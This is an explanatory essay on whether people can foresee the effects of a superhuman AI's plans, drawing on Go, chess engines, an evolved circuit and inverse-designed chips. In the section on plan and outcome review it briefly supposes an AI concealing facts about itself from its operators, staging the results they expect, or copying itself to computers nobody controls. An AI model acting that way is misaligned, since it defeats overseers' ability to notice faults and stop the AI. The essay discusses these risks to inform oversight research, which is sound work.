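# Can people foresee what a superhuman AI's plan will do before it is carried out?

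## What does it mean that people cannot foresee what a plan will do?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One of its older problems is how to judge proposals from a system that plans better than people do. If such a system designed a power grid or a vaccination campaign, the people deciding whether to approve the design might be unable to tell from it what would happen. A plan is any proposed course of action, whether a fixed list of steps or a rule for choosing steps as events unfold. An overseer is a person or group with the authority to approve, reject or stop a plan.

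The standard example is an air conditioner. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined showing a sketch of one to somebody in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house. That person could be intelligent. People in the Middle East built towers that funnelled cool breezes down into houses, and engineers in Song China used water power to drive fans. If a stranger proposed running river water over the walls, the householder would immediately understand why that would cool the house.

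An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when it is compressed and cools when it expands. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the gas. The hot gas sheds its heat through a coil outside the house and condenses to a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure coil indoors, where it evaporates, turns cold and absorbs heat from the room. A householder who has never heard of electricity and doesn't know that pressure and temperature are linked could follow every line of a sketch of this machine, and could perhaps get a smith to make the pipes. He would still have no reason to expect cold air, because he doesn't know the physics, even though the sketch hides nothing from him.

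### Four abilities

"Cannot foresee" could mean several things, and the householder's trouble is only one of them. A person might be unable to predict which plan the planner will choose before it proposes one. They might be unable to predict that the plan will succeed, whatever it turns out to be. Once they see the plan, they might not understand why it would work. Or they might understand why it would work but miss a side effect.

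If the stranger with the sketch had been right about everything for ten years, the householder could reasonably expect a cool house without understanding the drawing. People can also understand why a plan succeeds without knowing what else it will do. Refrigeration engineers in the 1930s knew exactly why their machines cooled. They filled many of them with chlorofluorocarbons, gases they liked because these neither burned nor poisoned anyone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974 that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

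### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Chess is the usual example of people predicting success without being able to predict the choices that lead to it. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they had to give up predicting its moves in order to build it, but they still knew that it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory site that Yudkowsky helped to build, describes this state of mind, in which people become less confident of an agent's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome as the agent becomes more capable. The name honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it,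 telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital uses a thought experiment to argue that this is more than ordinary ignorance. A weak chess player assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's next move. If there are 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, the player can give each 5 per cent and be well calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the player's probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents on every turn, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

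A surprising move can also be good or bad news for the player, depending on how the opponent chose it. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if its estimated chance of winning, EU[*z*], is higher than EU[*y*] for every other legal move *y*. If the player thought *z* unlikely because it looked poor, then seeing Deep Blue play it is evidence that *z* is better than it looks, and the player should expect to do worse. When RandomBlue plays the same move, the player should expect to do better, because the dice have landed on a bad move. Moves can surprise the player in these ways because nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the rules as fixing a vast structure of possible games, about which the stronger player knows more truths.

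Real chess players can also predict that an engine will win without predicting its moves. Kasparov said in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that top players no longer bother to play machines because "you know the outcome". The grandmaster Andrew Tang doubted his chances before he played the engine Leela Chess Zero, and he scored 4 points out of 44. Yet one of the engine's knight sacrifices struck him as a move nobody expects from a machine, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

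Strong chess players can often predict a stronger player's next move, but they are very unlikely to predict a whole game, and a long plan is more like a whole game than a single move. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, fitted a statistical model to large collections of games. For positions from top-level computer and computer-assisted play, the model projects that a player rated 2500, roughly grandmaster strength, would pick the engine's preferred move between 48 and 55 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent a move, and treating the guesses as independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion.

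Predictions of success can also fail, because they rely on a track record. For decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. In Jerusalem in November 2025, players rated from 1900 to 2463 played 31 slow games with an extra rook against a version of Leela built for handicap play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records 18 wins for the engine, 8 draws and 5 losses. The engine did almost as well against the titled players as against the rest, and no human won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, had already lost badly to the engine when it started a knight down. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he expected the loss of a rook to hamper the engine much more than it did, and was surprised to lose that match too, by 9½ to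 4½.

The engine does have limits. When it gave up its queen in exchange for a knight, Jeffery Xiong, another elite player, beat it 20–14 in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters tried and failed. But people found these limits by playing the engine, and experts had guessed wrong about where they were. When an AI proposes a plan in a field where it has never acted, people have no such record to consult.

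A more basic condition is that people know the AI's goal. In Yudkowsky's early essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is quite sure of arriving, only because the friend knows the way and wants the visitor to catch the flight. One commenter on the essay objected that this is unremarkable, since people can predict the temperature a thermostat will maintain without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty somewhat less mysterious. But people can predict the temperature because somebody set the dial. If overseers don't know an AI's goal, they can be certain that it will reach that goal and still have no reason to feel reassured.

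### What a written plan changes

AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* argues that because people can't predict a superintelligence's specific actions, they can't predict the harmful side effects of those actions either. That follows if the AI simply acts, but not if it first has to write its plan down and wait, because the overseers can then read the steps instead of having to predict them. They still need to see why the steps would work and what else the steps would do.

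This holds for a fixed list of steps. The old uncertainty returns if the plan is a rule for choosing steps later, or a proposal to build a more capable agent and let it do the job. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that when an agent designs its own successor, whoever approves the successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe or do. Yampolskiy (2019) has offered a formal proof that nobody can predict such actions precisely and consistently. An overseer can learn from the rule how the later steps will be chosen, which is useful but less informative than reading the steps themselves.

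### When a plan makes no sense even on sight

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. His example is a beginner facing a strong chess program. The program is uncontainable on the board, because the beginner can't imagine everything it might play, but containable in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they seldom consider. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing odd things are of this type.

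An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people lack and builds strategies on them, so that people would not recognise a strategy as a good one even when shown it. The villagers might never have thought of putting river water on the walls, but they would understand the idea on hearing it. The air conditioner relies on facts they don't know, so they would not see why it was a good plan even when shown the design. Only this stronger condition is a direct threat to people who hope to catch a dangerous plan by reading it, because being surprised by a plan is harmless if the surprise wears off when they read it.

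Both conditions depend on the domain. *Rich domain*, a short companion entry, calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that people cannot search it for all the best strategies, because it is too large and irregular, and cannot easily use its known mechanics to rule out particular events. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in either respect, and anyone who learns the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player, however clever that player is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that extra thinking must also improve the results. If there is only one good solution and none of the alternatives hint at where it is, a superior mind may do no better than a human one.

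The entry on rich domains also ranks tic-tac-toe "in the real world" as richer than chess or Go as abstract games, because a real game has a person on the other side. A player who will do anything to win can annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. You can't tell from the rules of the game how many such options there are. Most of the tasks overseers would want an AI's help with are also in rich domains.

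"Facts that people lack" can mean consequences of rules they know or the rules themselves, and the difference affects whether an overseer can check a plan by simulating it. In chess, both players know the rules, but the weaker player misses some of their consequences. Surprising moves in Go, such as AlphaGo's move 37, also rest on rules that every player knows. An overseer who distrusts such a move can, with enough computing power, play the position out to see what happens. The householder with the sketch cannot check the air conditioner this way, because even a perfect simulation based on 11th-century physics would not show it cooling the room.

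One argument that an advanced AI would often be strongly uncontainable is based on particular domains. Human psychology, for example, is enormously complicated, nobody has a complete list of the ways to influence a person, and the ways discovered so far were often surprising, so it would be odd if there were none left to find. Another argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have put sensible limits on what people in the 20th would be able to do, even though their brains were the same, and it takes some confidence to think that the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

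People do seem to understand some domains, though. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so it is safe to say that no mind, however able, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. A weaker argument comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. If physics allowed travel faster than light, some civilisation would probably have used it to get here, so the lack of any sign of one is slight evidence that at least some of the more spectacular surprises do not exist.

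The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because 20th-century physics came from centuries of experiments as well as from thinking. An AI that has read what people have read and done no experiments of its own may not have discovered many new laws. The chemical argument doesn't provide much safety either. It rules out certain results, but overseers mostly worry about results that known physics allows, such as a pathogen, a financial crash, or the persuasion of a whole population. At least the last of these depends on psychology, where the case for unknown rules is strongest. People will probably be able to understand some plans properly and not others, with no reliable way to tell which are which.

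### Before or after

An overseer can judge a plan before anyone carries it out (plan review) or judge it by its results after someone has carried out some or all of it (outcome review). Outcome review requires much less understanding. The 11th-century household, given the machine and a supply of electricity, could learn what it does by switching it on in a shed and holding a hand in front of it, without knowing any thermodynamics.

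Outcome review allows harm to occur until somebody notices and stops the plan. If the harm is reversible, it is usually bearable, and the overseers learn something from it. If it is irreversible, as with a released pathogen or an AI that has copied itself to computers nobody controls, they learn too late to act on it. Of the two kinds of review, only plan review can prevent such a harm the first time. But overseers who approve only plans that make sense to them on paper will reject useful ones like the air conditioner, and people disagree about whether they would at least catch the disastrous ones.

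Some researchers hope to rely less on both kinds of review by building AI that accepts correction, meaning that it does not resist when its overseers stop or alter it. This would be valuable, but it protects people only against faults that somebody notices. The AI's willingness to be stopped helps only after a person has seen a sign of trouble, recognised it as trouble and reached the off switch in time. Arbital points out that an AI with a good model of its operators might conceal facts about itself, or work out which results they expect and arrange to show them. A fault can also go unnoticed without any deceit. For some forty years, anyone who owned a refrigerator filled with chlorofluorocarbons could unplug it, but no owner knew that protecting the ozone layer was a reason to do so.

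## What did experts miss in the moves of AlphaGo and AlphaZero?

Board games are useful for studying how well people review plans, because anyone can play out a disputed position afterwards to see who was right. The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Some of the strongest living players commented on the games as they were played, and they misjudged several of AlphaGo's moves.

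### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks, which are mathematical functions that a computer adjusts until their outputs fit a set of examples. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls them the policy network, which proposes the next move, and the value network, which predicts the winner. The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human experts, using some 30 million of their moves according to Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, and then improved the program by having it play against versions of itself.

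Before each move the program built a tree of possible continuations, exploring it many thousands of times. On each pass it walked down from the current position, and at every fork it took the move with the highest value of roughly

*Q* + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the continuations tried so far from that move, *N* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *c* is a constant. When the walk reached a new position, the program estimated who was winning there and used the estimate to update the *Q* of every move on the path. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

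The second term steers the search first towards moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. As *N* grows, this term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the results. A move with a tiny *P* is searched little unless the first few results through it happen to be good. The program can therefore find an unusual move of its own and still be badly prepared for an unusual move by its opponent, as happened in Seoul.

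### Move 37

In the second game, Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, put its 19th stone diagonally next to it, one line further in. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, conceding territory there in return for influence over the centre. Players often used shoulder hits against stones on the third line, but they usually thought that using one against a fourth-line stone conceded too much.

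Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Over the next few minutes, commentators suspected a slip, then admitted they didn't understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and then began to warm to it. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. By the end of the day Redmond was praising a "beautiful, innovative game", according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match by Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

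Google announced after the match that this move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure estimates how likely a person was to choose the move, which is the kind of estimate a network trained on human games can supply. People often misread it as the chance that the move would win. AlphaGo played the move because it came out best in the search, regardless of how few people would have considered it.

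A decade later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move "proved to be decisive", because the stone was ideally placed when AlphaGo won the game about a hundred moves later. The main developer of KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, rates the move less highly. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. A recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. This doesn't contradict the one-in-ten-thousand figure, because KataGo's network learned mainly from games against itself, so it predicts what a strong program would play. But the 25 per cent does suggest that finding the move takes good intuition more than enormous calculation.

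The developer's case seems stronger than Hassabis's. Anyone can download KataGo and check its evaluation, while Hassabis offers no evaluation of the alternatives to move 37. Even if a stone proves useful a hundred moves later, a different stone might have been just as useful by then. On the day of the game, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes that Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. KataGo's figures are estimates, and nobody has solved Go, but on present evidence move 37 was one of several good moves.

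The example is still some evidence after this correction, because top professionals had the whole board in front of them and mistook a good move for an error. According to KataGo's developer, the likely continuations were fairly obvious, and the hard part was judging whether the resulting shapes would be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. A commentator could have listed the continuations correctly and still not known which player they favoured. The developer also doubts that anyone could give a real explanation in words, rather than one that only stops people asking.

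The commentators' mistake was a false alarm, though. An overseer who made it would reject or delay a useful plan. To let a dangerous plan through, an overseer would have to see nothing wrong with a bad move, and move 37 is no evidence of how often experts do that.

Some of AlphaGo's other odd moves were easier to explain. Late in the same game, move 167 looked like a blatant blunder because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. But AlphaGo was maximising its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20. Experts who counted points thought the program was wasting them. They could correct this error once they learned the program's objective, but they would have needed to know much more to judge move 37.

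### When the stronger player is wrong

When experts can't judge a move, it is risky for them to rely on the program's own estimate of its chance of winning, as the fourth game shows. AlphaGo had a strong position, and commentators had begun to think Lee would lose, when he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board at move 78. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87, according to the messages from Hassabis in WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo then played a string of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

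Google gave move 78 the same one-in-ten-thousand chance as move 37. One player in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion among Go players, reasoned that a reply this unlikely would have appeared in very few of the continuations the program examined before Lee played it. That fits the formula, in which a tiny *P* keeps a move out of the search. If so, the 70 per cent was an average over continuations in which Lee mostly played other moves. An overseer who had asked for the program's actual estimate would have received a wrong number with no sign of the error.

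In the fifth game, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake and suspected that the program had missed a sequence that human players learn to recognise as a pattern. Hassabis said during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on. Yet the match log, written after AlphaGo had recovered and won, includes the comment that the early move "could have been a creative and effective new move". Experts who have misjudged a move like 37 have reason to doubt their later judgments, even when they are right.

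Go programs became far stronger after 2016 but still had blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It was not good at Go in general, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Team member Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play. Training KataGo against the attack did not completely remove the weakness.

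So a planner can be better than every human on average and badly wrong about a particular position. People can sometimes see this, mostly in sharp fights, where one sequence has to work exactly. KataGo's developer says that professionals still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in these fights. Nobody outplays the programs by better judging small advantages that build up over a whole game. This suggests that an overseer's checks are most useful where a step's consequences are close and forced, and least useful where they are slow and diffuse.

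### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Perhaps experts could learn to see what they had missed. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Even so, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

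They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position the search produces a chosen line of play and some rejected ones. The network turns every position along these lines into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step of the line, where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. They preferred a *v* with few non-zero entries. Such a list acts as a crude meter for some quality that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of than the alternatives. For plans whose point is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They called each list a concept, without knowing in advance what it stood for.

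Most of these candidates were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether what it learned carried over to others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

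One surviving concept involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example position, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen back to White's first row so the pieces can regroup on the other side. This plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black plenty of time to prepare, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

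In another example, the outcome depended on whether a black pawn had advanced one square. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, then retreated to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing the pawn. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. With the pawn advanced, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. Someone who judged the move to g5 by general principles would see only a wasted turn.

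The team tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied those puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
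|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The grandmasters called the ideas clever and "very nice", and also "not natural".

This result is encouraging but slight, because each round had four puzzles per concept and there was no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with players who search for hidden ideas for a living, which is fair, but a player who had just seen a dozen counterintuitive solutions would surely expect another. The filters also favoured concepts that a weaker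 player could pick up from examples, so the result is weak evidence about ideas that are hard to teach, and there may be many of those. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength and detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early stages of processing, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones.

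The grandmasters missed three quarters of the moves at first, but they could appreciate what the moves were for once they saw the continuations. For plan review, that reaction is at least as interesting as their scores. In Yudkowsky's terms, these ideas are more like the river water on the walls than the air conditioner. But the grandmasters needed to see the continuation as well as the move, they had time to study it, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Even after studying the solutions, they missed about half of the new puzzles.

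### What Go players learned after 2016

Go players have had much longer to study the programs' moves. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, said he had learned from the games to see things he had missed before, and his world ranking reportedly rose from 633 to around 300 within months. During the match in Seoul, the Korean professional Song Taegon said players were already reconsidering moves they had regarded as bad. Later, when strong programs became freely available, professionals abandoned some standard openings and took up others. AlphaGo's successor Master won all 60 of its online games against top players around the start of 2017, and in many of them the human was in serious trouble by the end of the opening. KataGo's developer thinks humans would get into such trouble that early less often today.

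The best measurement comes from *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and the quality of those moves improved. Because a program graded the moves, some of the improvement could come from players imitating programs, but imitating them well is still a real gain in skill because the programs win.

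It is less clear how much players understand. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. But in an interview that year, reported in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Amateurs have dropped some old openings mainly because the programs rate them badly, and many could not say what is wrong with them. KataGo's developer suspects that fast, reliable feedback on their own mistakes has helped players more than any new strategy has. If so, people caught up with the programs' ideas largely through outcome review, by trying moves and seeing what happened, over thousands of games in which mistakes did no harm.

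Overseers of a real-world plan would rarely get that much practice, and they would also lack other advantages that board games offer. The rules of Go are fixed and fully known, and both players agree on what counts as winning. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people can check a new idea there more easily than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A stone on a Go board also affects nothing outside the game, so once the experts knew who had won and how, they had no side effects of move 37 left to look for. In contrast, the refrigeration engineers of the 1930s built machines that worked perfectly but later contributed to the hole in the ozone layer.

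## What do working designs that engineers cannot explain show?

Engineers sometimes build a working device they cannot explain. Unlike a Go move, such a device can depend on physical conditions its makers never thought about. The classic example is an electronic circuit from 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Thompson let a desktop computer at the University of Sussex design it by trial and error.

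### A circuit from trial and error

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can change by writing to its memory. The chip had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and he used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, perform a simple logical operation such as AND or OR, and pass signals on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, completely described what the corner would do.

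The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the waves last about a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task could not be done.

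The computer used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was proportional to

|*k*₁ × *A* − *k*₂ × *B*|

where *A* is the total reading for the 1 kHz bursts, *B* is the total for the 10 kHz bursts, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer bred the other 49 from parents with good scores, usually by splicing two strings together, and flipped two or three bits at random in each.

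Thompson had to choose the score carefully. Earlier experiments checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, and they failed. A useful score had to give credit for very small improvements. When both constants in the score were set to 1, a quirk of the measurement gave a small reward to circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. Thompson picked values that gave those circuits a score of zero.

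The best of the initial random circuits produced 5 volts for both tones. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held the output almost perfectly at 5 volts for the low tone while still copying the high one. It then lost this behaviour, and for more than a thousand generations the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the circuit had swapped its outputs for the two tones, which did not lower its score because the scoring ignored which tone gave the higher output. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes vanished at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks in which he was busy with another project.

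### The cells that went nowhere

Thompson could read every bit of the final design. To find which parts mattered, he traced every path through wires and cells by which a signal could reach the output, then removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half of the circuit.

He then tested the cells on the chip. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, but they included some that Thompson had pruned. These cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when the program clamped them. The most important was a cell whose own result went to none of its neighbours. Clamping that result severely damaged the circuit's performance.

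Thompson suggested that these cells might be affecting their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram. Digital designers follow rules that keep such effects too small to matter, so that they can treat each cell as pure logic. The genetic algorithm had no such rules and scored circuits only on their output, so it did not penalize circuits for exploiting stray effects.

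The clamping test could miss small effects that added up. Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner made a difference too small for the program to detect above the background noise, but by the time it had clamped all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to finish the test himself, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a rare spike appeared. An overseer who tested the steps of a plan one at a time could similarly approve each step and miss a harm that builds up across them.

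Thompson and a colleague later tried to work out how the circuit measured time. It responded correctly even to a single pulse, within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. But every measurement they made indicated that the circuit was completely inactive during the pulse, so it was unclear how it could have recorded the pulse's length. They simulated the circuit on a computer and rebuilt it from separate small chips, but neither version worked. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

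The two researchers did learn that the odd cells sat beside the routes of some important signals and slightly changed their timing. They could also largely dismiss the worry that the circuit might run normally for a long time and then go wrong, even though they didn't know how it worked. Whenever the input went high, the whole circuit returned to a fixed state, so a slow drift into some bad pattern was very unlikely.

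### Changing the temperature and the position

While the circuit evolved, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. At those temperatures, the final circuit worked perfectly. Its output was steady for every frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz, and both test tones were well outside the uncertain range between those limits.

Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In the heat, the output sometimes flickered to 0 volts during the high tone, and in the cold it sometimes flickered to 5 volts during the low tone. Because the circuit had no clock, its timing depended on physical properties of its components, such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature.

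He also loaded the final population onto a different, nominally identical 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

These are small failures, and Thompson fixed the second one easily. But nobody could have predicted either from the 1,800 bits, which specified the connections exactly but contained no information about the temperature of the room or the electrical quirks of the patch of silicon where the circuit ran. Thompson discovered that the circuit depended on these conditions by changing them, and he could only change the conditions he thought of.

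As a remedy, he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from separate batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, and a circuit would need to work on all of them to score well. He thought this would probably succeed but did not promise it, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

### Radio chips designed backwards

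Thompson's circuit was an experiment, but engineers now use automated searches to design parts they hope to sell. Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. An engineer usually designs one by starting from a template of familiar parts, such as spiral coils, and adjusting the dimensions until the design meets its targets. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, points out that there is no reason to expect the best layout to come from such a template. Inverse design instead starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it.

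Engineers specify the structure's behaviour with scattering parameters. For each frequency, these numbers describe how much of a wave entering at one terminal bounces back and how much comes out at each of the others. A computer can calculate them for a shape by solving the equations of electromagnetism, but this is slow. Nobody has a general formula for working back from the parameters to a shape, so the computer has to try many shapes.

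*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) gives a small example. The layout is a 15-by-15 grid of squares, each with or without metal, which allows 2²²⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶⁷) layouts. The designers generated about 75,000 layouts with their scattering parameters, expanded these to 600,000 training samples, and trained a neural network to predict a new layout's parameters in less than a millisecond. A genetic algorithm then bred layouts as Thompson's had, but scored them using the network's predictions instead of measurements on a real device. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) used the same kind of method at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and built two working amplifier prototypes.

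In the Princeton group's 2023 amplifier, a seemingly arbitrary patch of metal carries power from the transistors to the output. The amplifier works from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide band, at an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent and with a maximum output of roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts. Sengupta's team later worked with Uday Khankhoje of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on a method that designs such structures together with the circuits around them. Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) reports that the method does in hours what used to take weeks of skilled work. Sengupta said of the structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

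He also said that the AI can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, including elements that don't work, and that human designers still have to correct them. They presumably catch many of the faults by simulating and measuring the design, which requires them to know what it should do but not why it works. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes a similar division of labour, in which the AI picks out promising layouts and engineers verify them before manufacture.

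The Princeton methods have since automated more of the design work. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), a program that learns by trial and reward chooses the circuit, and inverse design produces the metal structures. The group made and measured chips designed this way. *Dall-EM* (2025) treats layouts as pictures and produces them in seconds with a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. Sengupta described the research in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026 and said one amplifier's layout reminded him of a QR code. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* relays the claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

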